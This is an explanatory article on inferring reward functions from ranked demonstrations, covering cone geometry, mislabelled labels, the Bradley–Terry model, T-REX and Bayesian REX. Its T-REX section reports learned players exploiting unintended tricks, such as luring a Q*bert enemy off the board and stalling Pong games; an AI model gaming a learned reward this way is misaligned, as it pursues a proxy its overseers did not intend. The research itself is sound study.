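# Learning rewards from ranked demonstrations: what an ordering reveals and what mislabelled preferences do to it

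## Ranked demonstrations and the rewards they could imply

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from their behaviour or judgement, so nobody has to write the goal as a formula. In one version, learning from ranked demonstrations, someone performs a task several times, or watches a robot perform it, and orders the attempts from worst to best. The program then looks for a scoring rule that would produce the same order. None of the attempts needs to be good. Inferring the right rule is difficult because many scoring rules usually fit one ordering, and people sometimes put two attempts the wrong way round.

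The approach suits tasks that people find easier to judge than to specify or perform. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, give the example of a non-expert trying to teach a robot a household chore by moving its arm by hand. The demonstration will probably be clumsy, but the same person may easily tell a better attempt from a worse one.

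### Trajectories, returns and features

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (such as where a robot is and what it is carrying), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which in the simplest version gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward on average. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, usually with the actions in between. A demonstration is a trajectory that someone shows to the learner.

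The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. Many papers discount later rewards. For example, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. For short trajectories one can set γ to 1, which leaves the plain sum.

A reward function could in principle be any function at all, so most of the theory narrows the field. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), think of the expert as maximising a linear combination of known features, a feature being anything measurable about a state. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s and w for the reward weights, which specify how much each feature counts. The reward is then w·φ(s), each feature value times its weight, added up. Summing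 along a trajectory gives

return = Σ w·φ(s_t) = w·Σ φ(s_t) = w·Φ,

where Φ, the vector of feature totals, adds up each feature over the whole trajectory. So a long recording shrinks to a handful of numbers, and two trajectories with the same totals get the same return whatever the weights are. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, point out that the features can be arbitrarily complex, for example the internal activations of a neural network, which makes linearity less of a restriction than it looks. It still matters which features are on the list. If the person cares about something that no feature tracks, no choice of w will express it.

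A preference label marks one trajectory as better than another, written B ≻ A when B is better. A ranking of n trajectories implies one label for every pair, or n(n−1)/2 labels in all. The theory assumes that the person ranking the trajectories has a true reward function in mind, even if they could not write it down. A mislabelled preference reverses the order given by that true reward.

### Why demonstrations alone leave the reward open

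Learning rewards from ranked demonstrations grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy, whereas Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

More than one reward function always fits the demonstrations. If every state has reward zero, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. The same is true of a constant reward if all runs last equally long. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Brown's lecture slides, *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, illustrate this with a toy navigation task that has five unknown reward values. The candidates include (+1, 0, 0, −1, 0), the same values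 times ten, a version with −1 in place of the zeros, all zeros, and all equal to some constant c.

Brown, Goo and Niekum proved that there are decision problems in which a learned reward picks out exactly the right optimal policy but gives equal returns to two other policies, one of which is far worse than the other under the true reward. An extra rule that excludes trivial answers such as the all-zero reward is therefore not enough. For example, a reward given only for a perfect performance identifies the expert correctly but doesn't distinguish a mediocre attempt from a very bad one. A learner with such a reward may do well until circumstances change and a perfect performance is no longer possible.

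Rankings help with both problems. Any strict preference B ≻ A excludes the all-zero reward, because it requires B's return to be higher than A's, and that reward gives both trajectories a return of zero. A label that compares the mediocre attempt with the disaster forces the learned reward to separate them. The reward functions that reproduce every label form the consistent set, and each new label either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged. Brown, Goo and Niekum also proved that a total ranking of the policies in a class never leaves more ambiguity than knowledge of the best policy alone. This result is fairly weak, since a total ranking already identifies the best policy, and ranking every policy a robot could follow is impractical.

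Skalse and colleagues observe that even unlimited comparisons cannot distinguish two reward functions that induce the same preferences over all trajectories. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the preferences unchanged. So does potential shaping, a less obvious change that they take from earlier work on policy optimisation. It assigns each state s a number h(s), arbitrary except that all starting states share the same value, and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over an infinitely long discounted trajectory these terms cancel, apart from −h of the starting state, so every return shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes.

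Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If the purpose of learning a reward is to compute a policy, it is enough that every remaining candidate reward function leads to a policy that is optimal under the true one. Skalse and colleagues call this the application's ambiguity tolerance. So it matters less whether a ranking determines w exactly than whether the remaining candidates for w would lead to different robot behaviour.

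### How poor attempts can point to a good one

Suppose a learner driver makes three bad attempts at parking, stopping 90, 60 and 40 centimetres from the kerb, and ranks them in that order from worst to best. A program that imitates the driver will aim for roughly the average, 63 centimetres. Conventional IRL has a similar problem, because it searches for a reward under which the demonstrations look close to optimal, and it may well settle on one that favours stopping about 60 centimetres out. A program that has to account for the order can find that the better attempts were closer to the kerb. If it gives distance a negative weight and then optimises, it will park closer than the driver did.

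Brown and colleagues write that standard IRL seeks a reward that "justifies" the demonstrations, while learning from a ranking seeks one that "explains" their order. Their ranking-based method, T-REX, often more than doubled the score of the best demonstration it learned from. Poor attempts are useful in a ranking because a feature that is common in the worse trajectories and rare in the better ones is probably bad.

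"Probably" is needed because the ranking alone does not justify extrapolating past 40 centimetres. A reward that peaks at exactly 40 fits the driver's ordering just as well. The program extrapolates because it assumes that reward is linear in distance, and it will be wrong if the driver wanted to leave room for a bicycle.

Brown, Goo and Niekum worked out a condition under which a learner is sure to beat its demonstrator. Take the gap between the optimal policy's expected return and the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. The learner does better than that average if the gap exceeds

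ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

Here ε_Φ is the largest difference, over all features, between the learned policy's expected feature totals and the optimal policy's, and ‖ε‖∞ is the learned reward's largest error in any state. The absolute values of the weights must also sum to at most 1. With γ = 0.95 and a reward that is never off by more than 0.01, the last term is at most 0.4. Bad demonstrations make the condition easier to meet, provided that the learned reward stays accurate. That accuracy is hard to get without a ranking, because bad demonstrations alone tend to produce an inaccurate reward.

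### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A ranking is compatible with many reward functions, so it makes sense to track how plausible each one is. Bayesian inference does this by starting with a prior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions before any labels arrive. The likelihood is the probability that the person would give these particular labels if a certain reward function were the true one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each reward function, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution over reward functions after the labels.

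If two candidate rewards start out equally probable, each has a prior of 0.5. The person then gives a label that would have probability 0.9 if the first candidate were true and 0.3 if the second were. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.45 and 0.15, and dividing by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The second candidate is now less probable but still possible. If its likelihood had been zero, its posterior would also be zero, and no later label could raise it.

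Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, set up IRL in this way, but used observed behaviour as evidence instead of comparisons. They assumed that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often but not always, which let them infer preferences from imperfect behaviour. The resulting policies did better than the demonstrator, judged by the demonstrator's own preferences. A full posterior also guards against a failure that Brown warns of, in which a program uses only the single best-fitting reward, and that reward reflects a coincidence in the data.

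### Where the idea came from

The first motivation came from robotics. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) considered swarms of small robots, where an expert can hardly demonstrate the right behaviour because no human can act as one member of a swarm. In their method, the robot demonstrates a policy instead, and the expert ranks it against the earlier ones. The program estimates a return from the ranking and uses the estimate to propose a new policy, and the loop repeats. The expert only has to know which of two behaviours comes closer to the goal. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) built on this framework in *APRIL*, again arguing that people who can neither design a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour can often still rank what they see.

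The learning step in the 2011 work already has the same basic structure as most later methods. Akrour and colleagues described each policy by the fraction of time the robot spent in each sensor-and-motor state, and scored it with a weighted sum of those fractions. Ranking t policies gives t(t−1)/2 ordering constraints. Each constraint requires the better policy to outscore the worse by at least 1, with a penalty for violations. The program looks for small weights that incur little penalty. It outputs one set of weights and does not show how many others would have fit the ranking. Human patience was the main practical limit, so Akrour and colleagues wanted a competent policy after a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings.

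In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) used rankings to learn a reward for conversation software, because it is hard to specify by hand what makes a chat pleasant. Ordinary IRL cannot use annotators' ratings of dialogues, because it treats all the example dialogues as equally appropriate. They converted the ratings into pairwise preferences and estimated a reward from those, and their method outperformed the competing algorithms they tried. Using only the order is sensible because one annotator may give a 5 where another would give a 4.

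The same year, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) described a method that shows an expert pairs of short trajectories from the same starting state and asks which is better. The method infers a posterior over the policy the expert has in mind, rather than over rewards. It assumes that the expert prefers the trajectory that looks more like what that policy would do, but is more likely to err when the two are hard to tell apart. The method learned effective policies on four benchmark tasks, and choosing the questions carefully could be much more efficient than asking at random. But the expert in these experiments was a program that made errors exactly as the model assumed, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work with people whose mistakes have some other source.

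### A delivery robot

Methods can be compared by hand on a small example. A robot carries parcels across a wet courtyard in four demonstrations, each described by two features, the number of deliveries it makes and the number of puddles it enters. Its owner values a delivery exactly as much as they dislike a puddle, so the true weights are (0.71, −0.71). Only the ratio of the weights affects the order, so they are scaled to give the weight vector a length of about 1.

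| Demonstration | Deliveries | Puddles entered | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1.42 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −0.71 |

The true order from best to worst is therefore B, A, C, D, which gives six preference labels. Each demonstration's return is 0.71 higher than the next one's. No run combines many deliveries with dry wheels, which is what the owner wants. Three deliveries with no puddles would return 2.13. The learner sees the feature totals and the labels, but not the weights or the returns.

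The conclusions a learner should draw from a ranking depend on how it treats the labels. It can treat them as strict constraints that the true reward must satisfy, or as noisy evidence, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, in which errors become rarer as the difference in return grows. It can also allow for mistakes that occur regardless of the size of that difference, or treat the order as incomplete and seek additional information. These approaches differ on how many demonstrations a learner needs and in what mix, how much random labelling errors matter, and what happens when the errors follow a pattern.

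## Treating a ranking as a set of strict constraints

The most direct way to use a ranking is to assume that every comparison in it is correct. If the delivery robot's owner ranks B above A, the learner permanently rules out any reward function that gives A the higher return. When reward is linear in the features, this rule has a simple geometry, and much of the theory about what a ranking can reveal depends on it.

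### From labels to a cone

The return of a trajectory is w·Φ, so B ≻ A means that w·Φ_B is greater than w·Φ_A, or

w·(Φ_B − Φ_A) > 0.

The learner knows both feature totals, so only w is unknown. The inequality confines w to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary that passes through the origin at right angles to Φ_B − Φ_A. With several labels, w must lie where their half-spaces overlap. This overlap is a convex cone, because if two weight vectors satisfy every label, so does any positive multiple of either and any weighted average of the two. Finding a point in the cone is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of constraints.

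The delivery robot has two features, so weight vectors of length 1 lie on a circle and an angle describes each one. At 0° only deliveries count, at −90° only avoiding puddles counts, and at 90° the robot earns reward only by driving into puddles. The owner's true weights, (0.71, −0.71), lie at −45°.

Run B makes two more deliveries than A and enters one more puddle, so the label B ≻ A has the difference vector (2, 1). It permits the half of the circle from −63.4° to 116.6°, where two deliveries outweigh one puddle. The label A ≻ C has the difference vector (−1, −2) and permits the half that ends at −26.6°, where two puddles outweigh one delivery. The two halves overlap only between −63.4° and −26.6°, so two correct labels about mediocre runs narrow the possible weights to about a tenth of the circle, centred on the truth. Within that range, a puddle is between half and twice as bad as a delivery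 is good.

### Labels that repeat one another

A ranking of four demonstrations supplies six labels, but three of them imply the rest. B ≻ C follows from B ≻ A and A ≻ C because

Φ_B − Φ_C = (Φ_B − Φ_A) + (Φ_A − Φ_C),

and if w has a positive product with each term on the right, it has a positive product with their sum. The same addition works along a ranking of any length. For m demonstrations, the m − 1 labels between neighbours imply all m(m−1)/2. Twenty ranked demonstrations give 190 labels and at most 19 separate constraints.

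Even the neighbouring labels can be redundant. The difference vector for C ≻ D is (2, 1), the same as for B ≻ A, so once the learner has ranked A, B and C, adding demonstration D doesn't constrain the reward further. In general, a label is redundant when its difference vector is a sum of positive multiples of other labels' difference vectors. A linear program can identify these labels for removal.

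The short list that remains can be used to test whether another robot's existing reward function agrees with a person's. In *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), a tester shows the robot pairs of trajectories and records which one in each pair it ranks higher. If the pairs are well chosen and the robot ranks them all correctly, every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the person. The inequalities have to be strict, because otherwise a robot with the all-zero reward would pass. The proof also requires the robot to maximise a reward that is linear in features it shares with the person.

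These tests can be very short. In a small grid world with a goal, plain ground and water, two questions were enough, one comparing the goal with more walking and one comparing ground with water. In a simulated driving task, one test reached perfect accuracy with only six of the 100 preferences collected. Those preferences came from a program that always answered according to a fixed reward. A pilot with labels from people produced a test with 72% accuracy, but the pilot does not separate labelling mistakes from other possible causes of the lower accuracy, such as a missing feature.

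### How fast the consistent set shrinks

Each half-space removes half of all directions, so one might hope that the consistent set halves with every label. Brown, Goo and Niekum proved a theorem to this effect as part of their work on D-REX, a method that generates its own rankings by adding more and more random actions to an imitated policy. Their proof counts candidates. Suppose there are J₀ false weight vectors and a large stock of correctly labelled trajectory pairs, from which the learner draws at random. The first pair eliminates about half of the false candidates. If every false candidate conflicts with roughly the same share of the pairs, the next pair eliminates half of those that remain, and after k labels

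J_k = J₀ / 2^k.

Eliminating x% of the false candidates then takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) labels, regardless of the number of features. That is about 3.3 labels for 90% and 6.6 for 99%.

The weak point is the assumption that each label removes an equal share of the remaining candidates. A candidate that points almost directly away from the true weights conflicts with nearly every pair and disappears at once. A candidate 2° from the truth conflicts with only about one pair in ninety, even if the difference vectors are spread evenly over all directions, and will probably survive dozens of labels. For two features, the expected share of the circle that remains after k correct labels with random directions is 1/(k + 1). This matches the theorem after one label, but after seven it is 1/8, where the theorem gives 1/128. With many features, most candidates start roughly at right angles to the truth,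 so each early label does remove about half of those left, and the slowdown comes later.

Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009) describe the same contrast in a closely related problem, where a learner must find a plane through the origin that separates labelled points in d dimensions. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, reaching an error rate of r takes about d/r labels if the points arrive at random, and about d·log(1/r) if the learner chooses which points to label. Exponential shrinkage is therefore possible, but it generally requires choosing the comparisons.

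Real rankings are even further from random half-spaces, partly because labels from a ranking share trajectories and so depend heavily on each other. Brown, Goo and Niekum themselves call sampling such half-spaces infeasible in practice. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies n objects at known positions in d-dimensional space, which a person ranks by their distance from an unknown ideal point. The model also covers linear scores. Only about n^(2d) of the n! conceivable rankings are geometrically possible. For 100 objects in five dimensions, specifying the ranking takes fewer than 70 bits, compared with about 525 for an arbitrary order.

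The learner can therefore deduce the answers to most comparisons. Once it has placed k objects, the probability that comparing a new object with a given old one adds information is on the order of 1/k². Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm skips comparisons whose answers it can deduce, so the average number it needs is proportional to d·log n. A learner that picks pairs at random needs nearly all 4,950 possible comparisons to be sure of the order of 100 objects.

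Another reason is that trajectories differ in some features much more often than in others. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, used a grid world where stepping on lava carried by far the largest penalty. Random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in their contact with lava, so many comparisons gave little information about the weight on lava.

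The same work makes the best theoretical case for comparisons. Comparisons can relate any two trajectories, including two bad ones, and Larian and colleagues prove that with unlimited data they leave a strictly smaller set of consistent reward functions than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. With a budget of five queries, however, demonstrations of optimal behaviour left a smaller set than comparisons did, because each demonstration implies that its actions are at least as good as every alternative along the way, whereas a comparison adds a single half-space constraint.

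### Choosing pairs and measuring what the learner knows

Random pairs can waste questions, so one option is to construct more informative pairs. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, treat the consistent set as a region on the unit sphere. Their procedure finds a point near the middle of the region and constructs two hypothetical outcomes whose difference vector defines a boundary through that point. Whichever outcome the person prefers, the answer rules out a large part of the region. The number of questions grows in proportion to n·log κ, where n is the number of reward terms and κ rises with n and with the precision required. This guarantee comes from existing optimisation theory, and Shi and Knox did not test the procedure on people.

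The size of the consistent set is only a rough guide to how much a learner knows. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, measure alignment by the mean cosine of the angle between each candidate in the set and the true weights. The mean is 1 if only the true weights remain and 0 if the whole circle remains. For the delivery robot, it is 0.20 after B ≻ A alone and 0.98 after A ≻ C is added.

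The measure averages the candidates' cosines, instead of taking the cosine of the average candidate, so that it reflects uncertainty. For example, the label B ≻ C permits the half-circle from −135° to 45°, whose midpoint is the true direction, −45°. The average candidate therefore has a cosine of 1, although half the circle is still possible. The mean cosine is 0.64.

Mirenzi and Admoni also measure the information in each label. A label that halves the set gives one bit, and one that leaves a quarter of it gives two. B ≻ A gives one bit, and A ≻ C gives another 2.3 because it removes 80% of what was left. A learner that picks its own question can expect at most one bit, because it doesn't know the answer beforehand and its best question splits the set evenly. A teacher who knows the true weights can pick pairs that remove much more.

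The information required grows with the number of features. Mirenzi and Admoni show that a mean cosine of 1 − δ in d dimensions takes at least

d(1 − 2δ)² / (2 ln 2) − 1

bits, for any δ below one half. With 100 features and a target of 0.9, that is 45 bits. Eliminating 99% of the candidates, which sounds impressive in the D-REX formula, takes 6.6. A learner with many features can discard nearly everything and still have a poor idea of what the person wants.

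In simulations with 10 to 30 features and error-free answers, the learner needed about 1.6 comparisons per feature to reach a mean cosine of 0.8 when it chose the comparisons itself, and about half as many when an ideal teacher chose them. With four teachers who took turns without seeing each other's pairs, the number rose to about 1.1 per feature, because they repeated lessons the learner had already absorbed. It fell to about 0.95 when the learner began each turn by showing a pair that corrected the teacher's outdated view of what it had learned. Mirenzi and Admoni then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot to lay a table. These corrections also raised the final mean cosine there, but the effects were small.

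### What an order can never fix

Some uncertainty remains no matter how many correct labels the learner receives. For example, the labels don't determine the scale of w, though this is harmless if the learner only needs a policy.

A fixed reward per time step can do more damage. Suppose the reward includes a constant c at every step. This adds cT to the total reward of a T-step run, so if all the demonstrations last T steps, c cancels from every comparison. Here c is the weight on a feature whose total is T for every trajectory. That feature's entry in each difference vector is zero, so the consistent set extends without limit in both directions along it.

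If the robot always works for the same length of time, c doesn't affect its behaviour. But if it can end a run by parking, a positive c may lead it to finish its deliveries and then drive round the dry part of the courtyard for ever, while a sufficiently negative c makes it park before delivering anything. The ranking fits either value of c equally well. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, when people judge trajectories by their summed reward, two reward functions that differ by a constant produce identical preferences but can have different optimal policies in tasks that end on success or failure. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, also treats constant shifts as harmless only where episode length is fixed or controlled. Comparing runs of different lengths helps, because c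 then no longer cancels out.

A ranking also doesn't directly measure how much better one trajectory is than another. This can matter when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the robot's owner prefers a dry parcel to a wet one, and a wet parcel to a lost one. A short cut usually delivers the parcel dry but sometimes loses it, while the long route always delivers it wet. The order of the three outcomes doesn't determine which route is better, because that depends on how much worse a lost parcel is. Skalse and colleagues conclude that even error-free comparisons of single trajectories can be too ambiguous for finding an optimal policy in such environments. Comparisons between gambles would supply the missing information.

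If people err more often when two returns are close, and their error rate follows a known formula, we can also work out the size of the gap from how often many repeated comparisons disagree. Skalse and colleagues prove that an unlimited supply of such noisy comparisons leaves less ambiguity about the reward than an unlimited supply of perfect ones. The result depends on knowing the exact form of the noise.

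Other gaps come from the environment in which the person gives the labels. If every delivery in the courtyard involved exactly one puddle, all the difference vectors would be multiples of (1, 1). From the labels, one could then learn whether a delivery is worth a puddle, but never how bad a puddle is by itself. Larian and colleagues prove that if one environment lacks a direction of difference that another has, even unlimited correct feedback in the first leaves ambiguity that feedback in the second could resolve. Their remedy is to vary the layout. They used a program that knew the true reward to select informative layouts and then informative queries within them. On layouts the learner had never seen, the learned rewards led to no loss in simple grid worlds and close to zero loss in the lava world. The same number of randomly chosen queries left clear losses in both.

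### What one wrong label does

Every guarantee so far depends on the constraints being true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes this condition explicit for a related method, which uses an upper limit on how far each imperfect demonstrator is from optimal instead of rankings. Each limit becomes a set of linear constraints, and the set of rewards consistent with all of them can only shrink as demonstrators are added. The proofs assume that no limit excludes the true reward. If one does, the set can still shrink as demonstrators are added, but it no longer contains the true reward.

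Suppose the robot's owner puts C above A by mistake, so the ranking reads B, C, A, D. The label C ≻ A now permits only angles above −26.6°, and B ≻ C permits only angles below 45°. The consistent set runs from −26.6° to 45° and excludes the true angle, −45°. For 63% of the angles in this set, the robot earns reward by entering puddles. The mean cosine falls from 0.98 to 0.55. The learner has no sign of the mistake, because all six labels are still consistent with one another. The set also covers only a fifth of the circle, so the answer looks fairly confident.

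A bigger mistake can be easier to detect. B and D are at opposite ends of the true order, and their returns differ by 2.13, three times the difference between A and C. If the owner reverses only that label, the other five still include B ≻ A and A ≻ D, which imply B ≻ D. No weights satisfy both B ≻ D and D ≻ B, so the consistent set is empty. The learner can detect that some label is wrong, but not which one.

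Swapping two neighbours always leaves a coherent ranking, but the error may still be detectable from the features. If the owner swaps A and B, the label A ≻ B requires exactly the opposite of C ≻ D, because C − D equals B − A, so again no weights satisfy both. Without D, the same mistake would have left a range of possible weights, from −135° to −63.4°, and gone unnoticed. D is therefore useful as a check, even though it added nothing when the labels were right. Of the six labels in this example, the owner could reverse only A–C on its own without producing a contradiction.

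A procedure that avoids redundant questions loses this protection. Shi and Knox list freedom from conflicting answers as an advantage of their method, and the method does save effort. But each question splits the current set of candidate weights, so some candidates remain whichever answer the person gives, and a wrong answer can never produce a contradiction. Mistakes may also become more likely as the procedure goes on, because once the set has narrowed around the true weights, a boundary through its middle passes close to them, and the person is almost indifferent between the two outcomes. These late mistakes do less harm, since every remaining candidate is close to the true weights.

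More labels can repair part of the damage from the A–C swap. Suppose the owner also compares B with a run that makes the same three deliveries but enters a second puddle, and correctly prefers B. This extra label removes every angle above 0° and raises the mean cosine from 0.55 to 0.84. But the true weights stay excluded, because under the strict reading their likelihood fell to zero at the first mistake.

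## Treating a ranking as noisy evidence

When a learner treats labels as noisy evidence, a wrong label makes the true reward less likely but does not rule it out. If the delivery robot's owner ranks a slightly worse run first, that should count a little against the true weights, while ranking a disastrous run first should count heavily against them.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each trajectory a strength of exp(β × return), which is always positive and grows with the return. The model assumes that a person comparing two trajectories picks each with a probability proportional to its strength:

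P(B ≻ A | w) = exp(β w·Φ_B) / [exp(β w·Φ_A) + exp(β w·Φ_B)].

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives

P(B ≻ A | w) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β w·(Φ_B − Φ_A))] = σ(β w·(Φ_B − Φ_A)).

Under the strict reading, the difference vector Φ_B − Φ_A defined a half-space, but now it matters how far w lies inside or outside that half-space. If the person judges each pair independently, the likelihood of a set of labels is the product of the labels' probabilities.

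The confidence parameter β sets how reliable the labels are. Under the owner's true weights, the returns of runs A and C differ by 0.71. The owner would order them at random at β = 0, and correctly 67% of the time at β = 1, 80% at β = 2 and 99.9% at β = 10. The returns of B and D differ by three times as much, and at β = 2 the owner would reverse them about once in 70 comparisons.

Only the product of β and w enters the formula, so doubling w and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, and no set of labels can determine β and the length of w separately. And if some w satisfies all the labels, making it longer always raises the likelihood, so an unrestricted search for the most likely w never converges. Fixing the length of w at 1 solves both problems, but someone then has to choose β, and the right value depends on the size of the returns. A β of 2 describes a fairly careful judge when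 returns differ by about one, and a practically infallible judge when they differ by a hundred.

As β grows, this model approaches strict constraints. Each factor tends to 1 if w satisfies the label, tends to 0 if w violates it, and stays at one half if the two returns are equal. The product therefore tends to 1 inside the cone of consistent weights and to 0 outside it, so the posterior becomes the prior restricted to that cone.

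The two readings differ most when labels contradict one another. The consistent set is then empty, but every w still has nonzero likelihood at any finite β, and for large β the posterior concentrates on the weights with the smallest total difference in return across the violated labels. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) records a tie by entering both B ≻ A and A ≻ B, which favours weights that give the two runs equal returns.

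### Three candidates for the delivery robot

Suppose only three weight vectors are possible, and all are equally likely at first. W1 is the owner's true vector, (0.71, −0.71). W2 is (1, 0), which ignores puddles, and W3 is (0.71, 0.71), which rewards them. The owner ranks B above A above C, which is correct. With β = 2, the candidates give the three labels these probabilities:

| | W1 (dislikes puddles) | W2 (ignores puddles) | W3 (likes puddles) |
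|---|---|---|---|
| B ≻ A | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| A ≻ C | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| B ≻ C | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.611 | 0.103 | 0.007 |
| Posterior | 85% | 14% | 1% |

The label B ≻ A is correct, but on its own it would lower the probability of W1, the true candidate, from 33% to 29%. All three candidates satisfy the label, so a strict reading would treat them alike, but the gap between B and A is bigger under W2 and W3, which makes the label more probable under them. Nearly all the evidence for W1 comes from A ≻ C. As a strict constraint, that label would eliminate W2 and W3. Here W2 keeps 14%, because an owner who didn't care about puddles would still put A above C about one time in eight. If the owner took a fresh look at A and C and preferred A again, W2 would drop to 2%.

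### T-REX: the single best-fitting reward

Going through every candidate is only possible when there are a few of them. T-REX looks for just one, the reward function with the highest Bradley–Terry likelihood. Brown and colleagues represented the reward as a neural network, which takes in four successive frames of a video game and puts out a number. Adding up these numbers gives a predicted return for any stretch of play. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

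−Σ log σ(predicted return of the better run − predicted return of the worse run),

which is the negative logarithm of the likelihood with β set to 1. In effect, the network learns to classify which of two runs is better. It needs no record of the player's actions, and the program doesn't have to play the game until it has finished learning the reward.

The 12 demonstrations for each Atari game came from a game-playing program at different stages of its training. They make only 66 pairs, far too few to train a network on screen images, so T-REX trains on pairs of short snippets instead. It picks two demonstrations, cuts a snippet of 50 to 100 observations from the worse one, and cuts an equally long snippet from the better one, starting no earlier in the game. It then labels the snippet from the better run as better. Some of these labels will be wrong, since a good run can contain a dull stretch.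 The rule about starting points avoids comparing the late part of a poor game with the opening of a good one, and also encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. For most games, Brown and colleagues trained the network on 6,000 such pairs. Snippets didn't work for the racing game Enduro, where the resulting player scored nothing, so they used 2,000 pairs of full runs with most frames left out.

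A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then played 50 million frames to maximise the learned reward. Brown and colleagues used the true scores to rank the demonstrations, but they masked the score on the screen so that it was not in the network's input.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
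| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. These figures somewhat overstate its typical performance, because each is the best average from three training runs. Still, most margins are large, and the demonstrations were poor. With demonstrations by human novices, again ranked by true score, T-REX clearly beat the best human in three of five games.

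A high score doesn't show that the learned reward was right. In Q*bert, the predicted returns tracked the true scores poorly, and the program had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. In Hero, the program scored zero after learning from demonstrations that reached 13,235, which Brown and colleagues attribute to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game. T-REX outputs a single reward function, so nothing in its output warned of this failure.

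### Bayesian REX: sampling the posterior

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, kept the same likelihood but estimated the whole posterior. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples a distribution by moving through it randomly and spending more time where the probability is higher.

1. Pre-train a network that turns each game screen into 64 features. Part of the training is T-REX's ranking task. The rest needs no labels: the network learns to predict which action links two successive screens, what the next screen will look like and how much time separates two screens, and to redraw a screen from its features.
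2. Freeze the network, so that the reward is w·φ(s) and only the 64 weights remain unknown.
3. Run each demonstration through the network once, and store its feature totals Φ.
4. Start from a random w of length 1, and compute its prior times its likelihood.
5. Propose a new w by adding a little random noise to the old one and rescaling the result to length 1.
6. Divide the new prior times likelihood by the old one. If the ratio is above 1, move to the new w. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, or else stay put.
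7. Record the current w, and go back to step 5.

For the delivery robot, a proposal to move from W2 to W1 has a ratio of 0.611/0.103, or 5.9, so the program always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move only 17% of the time. If it proposes the two moves equally often, it ends up spending 5.9 times as long at W1 as at W2, which matches their posterior probabilities of 85% and 14%.

For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues set β to 1 and ran 200,000 steps. They discarded the first 5,000, which still depend on the random start, and kept every twentieth after that, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. The prior was uniform except that it excluded any w that gave the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return.

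The Bradley–Terry likelihood takes much less computation than the likelihoods in earlier Bayesian IRL methods. Those methods calculate how probable the demonstrator's actions would be under each proposed reward. That requires the value of every available action, assuming the best possible play afterwards, so a program must solve a new planning problem for every proposal. On an Atari game, a single sample takes more than ten hours of training on a powerful graphics processor. The Bradley–Terry likelihood only compares the returns of two recorded runs. With 12 stored vectors of 64 numbers, calculating the returns takes 768 multiplications.

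With 66 labels, Bayesian REX generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. If each sample took ten hours, generating 100,000 would take over a century. The five minutes do not include pre-training the features or training a player on the finished reward. Both need far more computation, but the program does each only once.

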